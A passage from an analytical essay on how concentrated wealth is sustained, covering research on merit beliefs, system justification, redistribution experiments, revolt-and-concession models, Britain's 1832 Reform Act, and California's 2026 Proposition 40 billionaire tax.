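Mistaken beliefs about effort can persist because they are partly self-fulfilling. In a model that Alesina built with the economist George-Marios Angeletos, people who think that income comes mainly from effort vote for low taxes. Low taxes encourage work, so effort explains more of people's incomes. In a society that starts out crediting luck and connections, voters choose high taxes, effort pays less, and luck explains more of people's incomes. The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole added a personal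 motive for believing that the world rewards effort. The belief may make it easier to get up early to study or work, so people may hold on to it even when the evidence is against it.

### Whether inequality persuades people that it is fair

If such beliefs grew stronger as wealth became more concentrated, owners could become richer without needing to persuade anyone. The sociologist Jonathan Mijs found something close to this in *The Paradox of Inequality* (2019), using 25 years of data from the International Social Survey Programme, which asks people in many countries the same questions. People in more unequal societies were more likely to explain success by merit and less likely to think that family wealth and connections mattered.

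Mijs attributes this to rich and poor increasingly living, studying and working apart as their incomes diverge. A nurse in a poor district compares herself with her neighbours, and differences in effort may well explain which of them do slightly better. She rarely meets anyone whose parents paid for a private school and a first flat. The children of the rich likewise compare themselves with people who nearly all had the same advantages, and among whom those who did best often worked hardest.

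Inequality could plausibly strengthen people's belief in merit, but a correlation between the two does not show that it does. Models of self-fulfilling belief imply that belief in merit may instead cause the inequality, by leading voters to choose lower taxes.

More recently, however, Ehmes and Gangl (2025), in *The paradox of inequality that isn't*, examined three decades of surveys from 39 rich democracies and found no evidence that rising inequality strengthens belief in merit. Instead, belief in merit declined and people became more divided over it. Ehmes had set out to replicate Mijs's result with his own data and could not, according to AlphaGalileo's *Social Inequality Harms the Foundations of Society*, a press release about the project. The paper appeared in March 2026 in the same journal as Mijs's, and Mijs sits on the journal's editorial board.

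Ehmes and Gangl's failed replication does not settle the question, but it tested the claim directly and is a reason not to assume that inequality generates its own support. The growing division they found also makes sense, because belief in merit flatters people who have done well and implies that everyone else is to blame for their own position. The belief may therefore do more to reassure the rich than to make the poor accept inequality. In *Attitudes towards income inequality*, Roex, Huijts and Sieben note that people in higher social positions tolerate inequality more, and argue that this gap is wider in societies where belief in meritocracy is strong.

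### Whether the poor defend the system

In the 1990s, the psychologists John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed that people are motivated to see the existing order as fair, even when doing so is against their own interests. They called this "system justification". People are uncomfortable depending every day on an arrangement they think is unjust, and if they cannot change it, they can still change their opinion of it. A badly paid cleaner might conclude that the owners of the building are cleverer than she is and deserve what they have.

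In 2003, Jost and three colleagues went further and argued that the poorest people should feel this discomfort most, because taking part in the system conflicts most sharply with their interests. The poorest should therefore sometimes defend the system more strongly than the rich do, a prediction known as the status-legitimacy hypothesis. If it were generally true, the people with the best reasons to withdraw their consent would be among the least likely to do so.

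Brandt (2013), in *Do the disadvantaged legitimize the social system?*, tested the hypothesis with large surveys from many years in the United States and from countries around the world. The average effect was usually close to zero or in the opposite direction, meaning that people of lower status saw the system as less legitimate. Brandt also found little evidence that the effect appeared at particular levels of inequality or civil liberty. FORRT's *Social inequality and the reduction of ideological dissonance on behalf of the system*, an entry in a catalogue of replication attempts, lists his test as a failed replication of the 2003 study.

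Later evidence supports this. *Subjective status and perceived legitimacy across countries* (Brandt, Kuppens and colleagues, 2020) reports new data from 12,788 people in 30 countries. People who placed themselves higher in society generally saw the system as more legitimate, though the pattern varied between countries and individuals. American research in *The Meaning and Role of Ideology in System Justification and Resistance* (2013) helps explain why poorer people can seem to support the system in some surveys. People of every status endorsed ideals such as opportunity for all, but mostly as a description of how society should work. People of low status were more likely to notice that American society fell short of these ideals.

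Defenders of system justification theory reply that it never predicted that the poor would approve of the system more than the rich everywhere. Some surveys and experiments have found this pattern, particularly among people who feel dependent on the system. Researchers have also measured legitimacy in different ways, from trust in government to belief that inequality is fair, and status can mean a person's income or perceived rank. A more basic reply is that the theory requires only that the poor approve of the system more than their interests would lead one to expect, even if they approve of it less than the rich do.

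The last reply protects the theory but makes it hard to test, because nobody knows how much approval self-interest alone would produce. A poor person may approve of the system without any special motive, because he hopes to rise or has never heard of a better one. The evidence against the bolder hypothesis is strong enough that owners would be unwise to count on the poor as their most loyal defenders. But many poor people do think the system is legitimate, and a rich minority needs only some of them on its side to win a vote.

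### Why people can doubt the rich and still not tax them

The share of American income that went to the top 1 per cent of families rose from 9 per cent in 1970 to over 22 per cent in 2012, but public support for redistribution did not grow. One explanation is that Americans didn't know inequality had risen so much. *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?* (Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues, 2015) tested this explanation. Its main online experiment had about 4,000 American participants, half of whom entered their household income and saw where they ranked by income and how much they would have earned if growth since 1980 had benefited everyone equally. They also learned that the economy had often grown strongly when top tax rates were high, and that very few estates pay federal estate tax.

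| View | Without the information | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality is a very serious problem | 28.5% | +10 points |
| The rich deserve their income | 18% | −5 points |
| Taxes on millionaires should rise | 74% | +5 points |
| The minimum wage should rise | 69% | +3 points |
| The estate tax should rise | 17% | +36 points |
| Government can usually be trusted | 16% | −3 points |

The information made people more worried about inequality but hardly changed most of their policy views. The tax rate they wanted for the richest 1 per cent rose by less than one percentage point on average, and support for food stamps did not rise significantly. Even without the information, fewer than one in five said that the rich deserved their income. The participants were volunteers from an online marketplace and may not have been typical Americans, but their answers show that a system of large fortunes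 may need little approval.

The estate tax was the main exception. Far fewer respondents wanted to raise it than wanted to raise taxes on millionaires' incomes, even though heirs have the weakest claim to have earned their money. The main reason seems to have been that respondents greatly overestimated how many estates pay the tax. Once they knew the true figure, about half wanted to raise it. Kuziemko and colleagues contacted some of them again a month later, and more than half of the effect remained, though only 145 people responded.

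Distrust of government explains part of the weak response on other policies. Nearly nine in ten respondents agreed that politicians in Washington work to enrich themselves and their biggest donors. In a further experiment, the researchers reminded people of lobbyists and of the government's rescue of Wall Street banks. The reminders lowered trust in government and support for nearly every programme to help the poor, without changing people's views of how much inequality there was. Support for the minimum wage held up, perhaps because employers pay it directly rather than through the government. A separate group saw what specific programmes would provide to a poor family, and their support for several of those programmes rose.

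Alesina and colleagues found a similar gap between belief and policy, which depended on respondents' politics. They showed some respondents a short animation about how rarely poor children become rich and how often rich children stay rich. Viewers raised their estimate of how many poor children would remain in the poorest fifth by almost 10 in every 100, and the change was equal among left-wing and right-wing viewers. Left-wing viewers became more supportive of the estate tax and of spending on education and other ways to equalise opportunity, but not of higher income taxes. Right-wing viewers wanted no more redistribution than before. They did not see unequal opportunity as a reason for government to do more, and about 80 per cent of them held a negative view of government in at least one respect, such as thinking that it could never be trusted or could do little about unequal opportunity.

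Evidence that weakens the justification for a fortune can still leave the fortune untouched, because people must also believe that a particular measure would reach the rich and that whoever collects the money would not waste or steal it. Owners who cannot persuade the public that they deserve their wealth may protect it nearly as well by persuading the public that politicians would make worse use of it.

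### Scandals, and good and bad billionaires

Scandals give people a specific culprit to blame, unlike statistics about inequality. Pepper Culpepper, a political scientist at Oxford, has argued with his co-authors that news of corporate wrongdoing can increase public demand for regulation. When a bank cheats its customers, its profit no longer comes from serving them, and if it escapes punishment, people have a concrete reason to think the system is rigged for the powerful.

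The experiment with reminders of the Wall Street rescue suggests that believing the system is rigged can have different political effects. Owners lose if people conclude that companies need stricter rules, but people who conclude that politicians and companies are in league may also refuse to trust those politicians with more tax revenue. A scandal is probably most dangerous to owners when it damages their reputation but not the government's, or when the proposed remedy leaves officials little discretion.

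Scandals also encourage people to sort billionaires into good and bad ones. Those who favour this approach would leave alone a founder whose product people freely chose, and target fortunes built on monopoly, fraud or political connections. They can appeal to the meritocrats, the largest group in both countries that Almås and colleagues studied. Critics reply that no billion-dollar fortune is clean enough to be left alone, because even an admirable founder relies on other people's work, patents, publicly funded research and a good deal of luck. They also object that praising a few good billionaires makes the whole distribution look better than it is. Libertarians reject the sorting because they think even a lucky owner may keep what he lawfully acquired.

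Elon Musk's fortune shows how hard the sorting would be. An admirer can point out that customers chose to buy his rockets, and a critic that the American government was an important customer. Both are right, and no accountant could say what share of the $902 billion came from each. Wealth taxes mostly avoid the problem by ignoring where the money came from. Proposition 40 would have charged an inventor and an idle heir the same 5 per cent, which made it simpler to administer but gave voters who admired the inventor a reason to reject it. Its supporters could have argued that billionaires should pay however they had made their money, because the public needed it or because others had sacrificed more, as campaigners have argued in wartime.

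## Concessions and the threat of revolt

When people think a fortune is undeserved, owners and governments can still win their acceptance with concessions, which may include money and a share in government. How much they have to concede depends largely on what those people could do if they refused.

### Why workers might leave profit alone

Karl Marx thought that private ownership of industry and universal suffrage could not last together. The vote would give political power to the poor majority while the owners kept their wealth, and each side could threaten the other. He called democracy in capitalist societies "only a spasmodic, exceptional state of things". The political scientist Adam Przeworski began *Material Bases of Consent* (1985) with this prediction, which by then looked wrong in much of the West.

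In Przeworski's explanation, profit is money workers don't get now, but it also pays for investment. If owners invest it and workers receive part of the extra output, workers may end up better off than if they had taken everything at once. Przeworski (2010) described the result as a compromise, in which workers consent to private profit because they expect it to raise their future income, and owners accept democratic institutions through which workers can press for more.

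Suppose workers could force a company to pay out 100 in extra wages today. If the company invests the 100 instead, yearly output rises by 10, and workers expect to receive half of that, so they would recover the 100 in 20 years. If they see only a four-in-five chance that the owner will invest the money and share the gains, they can expect 4 a year and would need 25 years, so a worker of 60 would do better to take the money now.

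Workers should therefore withdraw their consent when owners spend their profits on themselves or invest them abroad, when investment no longer raises wages, or when workers expect to lose their jobs before the gains arrive. The first sign would probably be larger wage demands and strikes. Przeworski thought workers might reject socialism even if it would eventually make them better off, because owners would stop investing as soon as they expected to lose their property, and incomes would fall for years before they rose.

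### When revolt pays

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson modelled the more drastic choice, in which the poor consider overthrowing the order. A simplified, single-period version uses three quantities: the share s of national income that the rich receive, the share m of national income that a revolt would destroy through fighting and disrupted production, and the fraction p of the population that is poor. After a revolt, the poor would divide the remaining income.

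Set average income at 1. Each poor person has (1 − s)/p without a revolt and would have (1 − m)/p after one. The poor gain if:

(1 − m)/p > (1 − s)/p, or s > m

The condition for revolt is that the rich take more than a revolt would destroy. The size of the poor population doesn't matter because it cancels out.

The rich can prevent a revolt by agreeing to a tax. Suppose the government taxes everyone's income at a rate t and shares the revenue equally among the whole population, at no cost. Each poor person then has (1 − t)(1 − s)/p + t. For this to be at least as good as revolt, the tax rate must satisfy:

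t ≥ (s − m)/(s + p − 1)

With s = 0.6, m = 0.4 and p = 0.9, the tax rate is 0.2/0.5, or 40 per cent. In a country of 100 people with a total income of 100, ten rich people start with 6 each and ninety poor people with about 0.44 each. A revolt would leave 60 for the poor, or 0.67 each. A 40 per cent tax leaves each poor person with 0.27 after tax and pays him 0.40, which also comes to 0.67, so he gains nothing by revolting. Each rich person ends up with 4.

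The table shows how the bargain changes if a revolt would destroy more or less, with s and p unchanged.

| Share destroyed by revolt, m | Tax needed | Each rich person has | Each poor person has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | None | 6 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 5 | 0.56 |
| 0.4 | 40% | 4 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 80% | 2 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |

In every row, the rich as a group keep exactly the share of income that a revolt would destroy. They are therefore safer when their wealth is hard to seize intact. Farmland keeps its value fairly well under a new owner, but a software company may be worth little if its engineers leave. Waste in the tax system makes the bargain more expensive for the rich. If a fifth of the revenue were lost before reaching the public, the tax needed to prevent a revolt in the original example would rise from 40 to 62.5 per cent, and each rich person would keep 2.75 instead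 of 4.

If the rich in the model are the top 1 per cent of American families, a revolt against them in 2012 would have left other Americans with more income only if it destroyed less than 22 per cent of national income, the share the rich received. A revolution in a modern economy could easily destroy more. The rich hold a much larger share of wealth, but that figure can't simply replace their share of income, because the model concerns income. Rich Americans therefore seem to have less to fear from revolution than from elections, since a tax passed by voters destroys far less. Advanced AI could change both the share of income that goes to the rich and the share a revolution would destroy.

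### Why a promise may not be enough

A 40 per cent tax prevents a revolt only if the poor expect the tax to last. Revolts usually need unusual conditions, such as a failed harvest, a lost war or a weak government, and once these pass the rich can cut the tax. The poor may foresee this and prefer to revolt while they have the chance.

Suppose, in the same example, that revolt is possible only in a fraction q of years, and the rich pay the poor only in those years. Even if the rich share all income equally whenever revolt is possible, a poor person gets 1 in those years and 0.44 in the others. If a revolt would permanently lower national income by 40 per cent and the poor weigh all years equally, they need an average of 0.67 to choose not to revolt. They get it only if q is at least 0.4. Below that, no temporary payment is large enough, so the rich have to offer a lasting guarantee, even though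 cash would be enough if the majority could always revolt.

Acemoglu and Robinson argued that the vote provides this guarantee, because it hands decisions about future taxes to the people who benefit from them, and because taking the vote away is harder than cutting a tax. But the vote may cost the rich much more than the 40 per cent tax. If taxation really were costless, poor voters in the example would choose a rate of 100 per cent, leaving each rich person with 1 instead of 4. The rich therefore have a reason to offer a vote that delivers less than voters want. In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2014) describe how European elites did this by keeping control of an upper house that could veto laws, and by keeping votes public, which made it easier to buy or intimidate voters. Some countries, including Italy, Germany and Spain between the world wars, later took the vote away.

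The rich may also choose force. In Aidt and Jensen's version of the model, the elite compares the cost of repression with the income it would lose under democracy in every later year. An elite that expected to lose 2 units of income a year, and valued each year's income at 95 per cent of the previous year's, would concede the vote only if repression cost more than 40 units. Where inequality is modest, the rich have less to lose from democracy, so they concede more readily. Both the poor's reason to revolt and the elite's reason to repress them are therefore strongest in very unequal societies.

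Some economists explain the welfare state in the same way. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, says that all advanced economies built one to stave off socialist revolution. This claim is too sweeping, but it fits some cases well. The German chancellor Otto von Bismarck introduced health insurance for workers in 1883, five years after his government banned socialist organisations.

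### Burning haystacks and the election of 1831

Researchers have tested this theory most closely on Britain's Great Reform Act of 1832. Before the Act, at most 3 per cent of the English population could vote. Large industrial towns such as Manchester had no members of Parliament, while landowners controlled seats in places with almost no inhabitants. Of the two main parties, the Whigs favoured limited reform and the Tories opposed it.

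From August 1830, landless farm workers burned haystacks, smashed threshing machines and extorted money across southern and eastern England. These were the Swing riots, named after Captain Swing, a mythical avenger whose name was signed on threatening letters to farmers. The rioters were mostly angry about hunger, low pay and machines, and few had clear demands about Parliament. The general election in the spring of 1831 became in effect a referendum on parliamentary reform, and the Whigs won.

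Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, asked whether the riots had frightened voters into supporting reform. They mapped 2,818 riots and counted the number within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. They compared these counts with the share of seats won by the Whigs and their Radical allies, allowing for earlier party support, local employment and the power of local landowners. Their combined share was 0.47 percentage points higher for each additional riot nearby. Riots between 50 and 75 kilometres away had no clear effect, which suggests that voters responded to violence they had seen or heard about from neighbours.

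The number of riots near a constituency did not predict how it had voted in 1830, before almost all of them took place. This suggests that the riots did not simply break out where people already favoured reform. Because the riots had spread along the roads from the village of Sevenoaks in Kent, Aidt and Franck also used each constituency's travel time from Sevenoaks to estimate their effect. Travel time affected how many riots a constituency experienced, but there was no obvious reason for it to affect the vote in any other way. This method gave a much larger effect, about 2.5 points for each riot.

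The average Whig share rose by 13.7 points between the two elections, from 42.9 to 56.6 per cent. Aidt and Franck say their smaller estimate explains about half of the rise. That seems too high, because the average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, and at 0.47 points each they would add about 4.5 points, or a third of the rise. The larger estimate would add 24 points, which implies that the Whigs would have lost ground without the riots. It is therefore clearer that riots helped the Whigs than how much they helped.

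The rioters got nothing from the Act. It gave the vote to more men with property and raised the electorate from 2 or 3 per cent of the English population to between 4 and 6 per cent. Aidt and Franck think that voters feared an alliance between the rural poor and middle-class radicals, and hoped that a limited reform would satisfy the radicals. The simple model leaves this out because it treats everyone outside the elite as a single group. In practice, satisfying the people who could lead a revolt, whom Beetham would call significant subordinates, may take much smaller concessions than satisfying everyone who would benefit from one.

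### What moved members of Parliament

The 1831 election took place because the House of Commons had approved the reform bill by only 302 votes to 301 on 22 March. The prime minister, Earl Grey, needed a larger majority to get it past the House of Lords. He had told the Lords that he wanted reform "to prevent the necessity of revolution", which is almost a summary of Acemoglu and Robinson's theory. But he needed the support of nervous aristocrats, so he had good reason to emphasise the risk of revolution whatever his own motives.

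In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck examined how the 466 English members present on 22 March voted. The Swing riots made no difference, perhaps because many members spent the winter in London. Violence in towns did seem to matter when they analysed it separately from other kinds of protest. An extra 10,000 participants in a member's county raised the probability that he voted for reform by 24 percentage points. But when they included peaceful campaigning for reform in the same analysis, only the campaigning and petitions had a clear effect.

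Members also considered their own interests. The bill took seats from many small boroughs but increased the number of county seats from 80 to 144, and landowners had great influence over county voters. County members were 27 percentage points more likely than other members to support the bill. The bill might have failed without these gains for landowners.

These results weaken the claim that fear of revolution explains the whole reform, but peaceful campaigning is hard to separate from the threat of violence. More than 100,000 people attended one meeting in Warwickshire in May 1830. A member might have been persuaded by the strength of public opinion or worried about what so many people would do if he refused them. Because the vote was so close, many small influences could also have decided it, including the illnesses that kept several members at home.

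Fear may have mattered more later. The Lords rejected the bill after the election, and Grey resigned in May 1832 when he could not get it through. Unrest followed in the industrial towns of the Midlands and the north. King William IV then promised to create enough new lords to pass the bill, and the Tories in the Lords gave way to avoid losing their majority there. The bill became law on 7 June.

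### Revolutions in other countries

We can't tell from one law whether the threat of revolution usually leads to reform, and researchers can't directly observe a government's fear of revolution. Aidt and Jensen used revolutions abroad as a proxy for that fear, reasoning that a revolution in one country would encourage rebels elsewhere and make other governments worry that they might be next.

Their data cover Europe from 1820 to 1938. They counted a revolution when at least two armed groups with substantial popular support controlled important parts of a state for a month or more, and left out coups and civil wars. For 12 Western European countries, they measured the share of adult men who could vote, or of all adults once women had the vote. For a broader group of countries, they recorded the years in which governments extended the vote to new social classes. In both cases they excluded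 a country's own revolutions and allowed for differences in income, schooling, urbanisation, trade and war.

One extra revolution elsewhere in Europe enlarged the electorate by almost two percentage points in the short run and raised the odds of a major reform by 75 per cent. For a country with a 5 per cent chance of reform in an ordinary year, that would raise the chance to about 8 per cent.

In March 1848, as revolution spread across central Europe, King Frederick VII of Denmark made hasty concessions, including a wider vote, to a crowd that had gathered outside his palace. But news of a revolution can spread ideas as well as fear. Some members of an elite may extend the vote because foreign reformers have convinced them that it is right, and it is hard to distinguish them statistically from those who are afraid.

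Evidence from Africa supports the idea that even a short-lived threat can bring lasting change. *Democracy and the Threat of Revolution* (2015), a Naked Capitalism column by Aidt and other researchers, estimates that riots caused by drought raised the probability of democratic change by 16.7 percentage points. Drought temporarily lowers people's incomes, so they lose less by protesting, and it drives some of them into overcrowded cities. Drought may also weaken governments in other ways, such as by reducing tax revenue, so the riots may not explain the whole increase.

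### Newly rich reformers and departing rulers

The political scientists Ben Ansell and David Samuels think these studies overstate the role of the poor. They argue that industrialisation made some people richer without giving them much political power, and that these people demanded wider voting rights because they feared a state run by the old elite would take their property. On this view, democracy comes from conflict among property owners, and the poor benefit later or not at all.

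The Reform Act fits this account in several ways. It gave seats to industrial towns and votes to the middle class, and Aidt and Franck found that industrialists were twice as common among the bill's supporters in the Commons as among its opponents. But landowners were also more common among its supporters, so the Act was not simply a victory of industrialists over landowners. Aidt and Franck think Parliament would have been reformed eventually without the riots, but not in 1832. The two theories are therefore compatible, since unrest may explain the timing and the demands of the newly rich may explain who got the vote.

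Michael Albertus and Victor Menaldo argue in a 2018 book that old elites design many democracies to protect themselves. Because a dictator can turn on the rich, they may feel safer under an elected government if they can write its constitution first. In Chile, Augusto Pinochet's military government adopted a constitution in 1980 that provided for unelected senators. That provision lasted until 2005, fifteen years after he gave up the presidency. Where elites succeed, poor citizens can vote but struggle to change how wealth is distributed, so the vote is a much weaker promise of future redistribution than in Acemoglu and Robinson's model.

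Owners may also use money to regain what they conceded in law. In *The Economics of Power Consolidation*, Papazyan (2025) models power as an asset that families build up, for example through lobbying and campaign donations, and use to win conflicts over resources. In the model, closely matched rivals can keep one another in check in a small society, but past a certain population size a few families end up with most of the power unless something intervenes. This mathematical result depends on assumptions about what power costs to build and how it helps families win conflicts, so it does not show that any particular democracy must become an oligarchy. The vote on California's billionaire tax was close even though opponents spent far more than supporters, which suggests that money has limited influence over political outcomes.

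### The poor cannot act as one person

The revolt condition is met when the poor would gain as a group, but each person decides separately whether to join. In the original example, a successful revolt raises each poor person's income by about 0.22, or half of what he has, whether or not he takes part. Suppose that by joining he raises the chance of success by one in a thousand. His expected gain from joining is then about 0.0002, which is very little for risking prison or death. The economist Gordon Tullock made this objection in the 1970s. It implies that a revolt may never happen even when s is far above m.

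Acemoglu and Robinson avoid the free-rider problem by assuming that people who take no part in a revolution get none of the benefits. This makes sense if the rebels seize land and divide it among themselves, but less so if the new government cuts rents or opens free schools, which help everyone. A better answer may be that people also rebel out of anger or loyalty, or because they see others doing it, as farm workers did when the Swing riots spread from village to village.

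Tullock's objection also supports one part of the theory. If the poor could always act together, they would be a permanent threat, and the rich could safely buy peace with yearly payments. Because the poor can act together only occasionally, they have reason to demand a more lasting concession when they can.

The rich have a similar problem. An employer who raises wages to make revolution less likely pays the whole cost, but all the rich benefit, so each would prefer the others to make the concessions. A government can overcome this by taxing all of them. Owners who fear revolt may therefore need a state strong enough to tax them.

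## Why people comply with arrangements they think unfair

Many people who think the rich have too much, and who get little in return for tolerating it, still go to work, pay their rent and leave other people's property alone. One explanation is that they have adopted the outlook of the rich without noticing. Critics reply that most people understand their position well enough and comply because refusing would leave them worse off.

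### Gramsci on consent

The Italian communist Antonio Gramsci, imprisoned by Mussolini's government in 1926, used the notebooks he began in 1929 to examine why workers in western Europe had not followed Russia's into a successful revolution. He thought that a ruling class normally governs through "hegemony", a leadership that other classes accept, and keeps force in reserve. In his account, priests, teachers and journalists spread a view of the world in which the rulers' interests seem to be everyone's. Eventually this view becomes common sense, and people take it for granted, for example, that a factory needs an owner.

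Gramsci thought workers' compliance rested on more than deception. He held that a ruling class has to make real economic sacrifices to keep its allies. He also thought a worker often has two outlooks at once, one he acts on when he helps his workmates and another he has inherited and repeats when asked his opinion. The conflict between them can leave him unable to act. Gramsci concluded that western socialists would need years of work in schools, newspapers and clubs before they could take power.

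### Obedience without a shared ideology

The sociologists Nicholas Abercrombie, Stephen Hill and Bryan Turner attacked a cruder version of this view in *The Dominant Ideology Thesis* (1980). They argued that ruling ideas had mainly kept the rulers themselves in order. To keep their estates whole, medieval landowners needed younger sons to accept that the eldest would inherit, and Christian teaching on marriage and obedience helped. The church had much less influence on what peasants believed, but lords could take a share of the harvest anyway. Modern media reach nearly everyone, but Abercrombie, Hill and Turner thought the message had become less coherent. They explained obedience largely by what Marx called the "dull compulsion of economic relations", meaning that people who own too little to live on have to find an employer, whatever they think of him.

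Michael Mann, another sociologist, had reached a similar conclusion in *The Social Cohesion of Liberal Democracy* (1970). He compared surveys from Britain and the United States and found no set of values that most people held consistently. Working-class respondents often endorsed general principles that favoured the existing order, but also agreed that big business had too much power. Mann called approval of one's lower position "normative" acceptance and resignation to it "pragmatic" acceptance. He thought that only people who share in power need consistent beliefs about society for the system to survive.

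Surveys may miss what people say among themselves. *Weapons of the Weak* (1985) describes a Malaysian rice-growing village where the political scientist James Scott spent about two years, from 1978 to 1980. Large farmers had begun to hire combine harvesters, and poor families had lost much of their income from cutting and threshing rice. The poor stayed polite to the rich in public, but in private they called them stingy, and some pilfered rice. Teams of women who planted rice tried to boycott farmers who had used the machines, but gave in when it seemed that outsiders would replace them.

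In a later book, *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), Scott distinguished a "thick" theory of false consciousness, in which the poor believe that their position is just, from a "thin" theory, in which they believe only that it is inevitable. He rejected the thick theory. He also doubted the thin one, because peasants and slaves have often imagined a world with the ranks reversed. One weakness of his method is that an observer who expects hidden dissent can read it into any joke or petty theft.

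A follower of Gramsci can reply that "there is no alternative" is also a belief, and one that owners have good reason to encourage. When workers drop a wage demand because they believe it would close their factory, they are responding to economic compulsion if they are right. If they are wrong, someone has persuaded them. Nobody can tell which without knowing what the owner would have done.

### Owners' power over governments

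Governments face the same uncertainty. The structural power of capital is the influence owners have because governments and workers need them to invest and stay. Charles Lindblom's *The Market as Prison* (1982) describes how it works. When a government adopts a policy that investors dislike, some of them invest less, even if they haven't conspired and don't intend to punish anyone. People lose their jobs and blame the government, so politicians learn to avoid such policies even when no lobbyist tells them to.

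In *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule* (1977), the sociologist Fred Block argued that officials protect capitalism because they themselves need tax revenue and public support, which both depend on a healthy economy. They therefore pay close attention to business confidence. Block expected them to defy owners mainly when that confidence mattered less, as in a major war, when the government directs much of the investment itself, or a deep depression, when owners have already stopped investing.

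This kind of power is hard to measure because people who make a successful threat don't need to carry it out. In addition, Lindblom's argument is about investment, and an owner can move elsewhere without moving his company.

### A tax that leaves investment alone

Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein tested the logic of structural power with a mathematical model in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (1988). In their model, a government that taxes only the profits owners spend on themselves can take a large share of that money without giving owners any reason to invest less. But owners who expect such a tax in the future have a reason to stop investing now.

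A simplified example shows why. Suppose an owner has 100, which he can spend this year or invest at 10 per cent and spend next year. The government takes a share t₀ of what he spends this year and t₁ of what he spends next year, so he can enjoy 100(1 − t₀) this year or 110(1 − t₁) next year.

| Tax this year | Tax next year | If he spends now | If he invests first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100 | 110 |
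| 40% | 40% | 60 | 66 |
| None | 40% | 100 | 66 |

A steady 40 per cent tax makes the owner poorer, but he still gains 10 per cent by waiting. If the tax has not yet begun but he expects it to, waiting would lose him about a third, so he spends the money at once. Investment may therefore fall before a reforming government has changed any law. The model assumes that owners cannot avoid the tax by leaving.

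### Proposition 40 and the residence date

California's billionaire tax was a tax on wealth, so the model does not apply to it directly, but its drafters faced the same problem that people could anticipate the tax and act to avoid it. A healthcare workers' union proposed it to replace federal health funding that Congress had cut. According to *Prop 40*, a guide from the Hoover Institution, a conservative-leaning research centre at Stanford, billionaires living in California on 1 January 2026 would have owed 5 per cent of their net worth, excluding directly owned real estate and pensions. The union filed the measure well before the vote but only 77 days before the residency date, to leave billionaires little time to move.

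At least six billionaires, including Google founders Sergey Brin and Larry Page, publicly left in those 77 days. Supporters argued that nobody could properly change legal residence so fast, because it means moving one's daily life as well as one's address, but courts would have had to decide whether that was right.

Governor Newsom was one of the tax's earliest opponents and tried to negotiate it off the ballot. WFTV reported that his office still called the tax fundamentally flawed after the union offered in June to cut the rate to 2 per cent. Newsom said he would prefer a federal tax on billionaires. This preference fits Block's account of officials who worry about revenue, since it is much harder for billionaires to leave the United States than to leave California.

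The Associated Press called the defeat of Proposition 40, California's proposed billionaire tax, on 9 November, with 52.8 per cent against and 47.2 per cent in favour, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax*. The Los Angeles Times' *Voters pass Proposition 42, barring new taxes on personal assets* (2026) reported just over 51 per cent support for Proposition 42, the ban on new taxes on financial assets, with about 96 per cent of votes counted. These figures may not be final, because the state had until 11 December to certify the results.

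### Why estimates ran from $30 billion to $100 billion

CBS News reported a Stanford estimate that departing billionaires had taken about $540 billion, or 30 per cent of the state's billionaire wealth, out of reach of the tax. That implies a total of about $1.8 trillion before they left. A 5 per cent tax would have raised about $90 billion from that total and about $63 billion from what remained.

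The union's advisers calculated that a 5 per cent tax on $2.19 trillion would raise $109.5 billion. They subtracted a tenth for avoidance, which left roughly $100 billion. Economists at the Hoover Institution explained their much lower figure in Liberty Lens' *The Fiscal Losses from California's Billionaire Tax Act*.

| Hoover economists' steps | Revenue |
|---|---|
| 5% of $2.19 trillion | $109.5 billion |
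| Leave out homes and people who had moved away earlier | $94.2 billion |
| Leave out the six who left before 1 January | $67.5 billion |
| Allow for departures that nobody announced | $40 billion |

The correction for earlier moves is sound. Oracle founder Larry Ellison had left in 2020, and counting him added over $12 billion. Leaving out the six assumes they would have won in court. The last step is the least certain because it applies evidence from European wealth taxes to a one-off American tax with a backdated residence rule. The $30 billion estimate comes from a version of the same research that also allows for defeats in court.

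In *California Billionaires*, Boll, Saez and Zucman (2026) also excluded Ellison but still estimated that the tax would raise about $100 billion. They counted Page and Brin as Californians and used share prices from July 2026, by which time billionaires' wealth in the state had reached $2.3 trillion. Saez had advised on the design of the tax without pay. The state's analysts predicted only "tens of billions", according to the California Secretary of State's *Imposes One-Time Tax on Certain Taxpayers*.

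### What the state would lose if billionaires left

The Hoover economists also argued that California would lose money overall, because departing billionaires would stop paying state income tax. Their central estimate was a net loss of $24.7 billion, and 71 per cent of their simulations showed a loss.

Their method assumes that the lost income tax grows every year forever. The total loss in today's money is L/(d − g), where L is the loss in the first year, g is the rate at which the loss grows, and d is the rate at which the state discounts future money. If d is 3 percentage points above g, losing $2 billion a year is equivalent to losing about $67 billion today, far more than the $40 billion the tax would raise. Losing $1 billion a year is equivalent to losing about $33 billion today, which is less than the tax would raise. The state's analysts expected to lose less than $1 billion a year.

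In CPA Practice Advisor's *Will California's Billionaire Tax Pay Off?*, David Gamage, a law professor who helped write the measure, objected that a one-time tax gives nobody a reason to keep leaving indefinitely. The Hoover economists' best reply is that the tax might have been repeated. The measure would have removed a constitutional limit on taxing financial assets, and California had already extended a temporary income tax rise from 2012. Voters made that rise permanent on the same day they rejected the billionaire tax.

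Boll and colleagues estimate that billionaires pay only 2.4 per cent of California's income tax, and the very richest pay especially little relative to their wealth. Warnings about the budget still sounded plausible because the top 1 per cent of earners pay 40 to 50 per cent of the tax. Brin paid an average of $52 million a year in state income tax on his Google holdings from 2019 to 2025. His bill under Proposition 40 might have been $13 billion, according to Business Standard, or about 250 years of income tax at that rate. His departure therefore threatened the proposed tax far more than it threatened the existing budget.

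The state might also lose future companies if founders moved away, but neither side could measure that risk well. The departure of existing companies' owners matters less, because California taxes corporations on their sales in the state, wherever their owners live. Some billionaires said they would stay. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, promised to remain for eight years, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, supported the tax.

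### What each side spent

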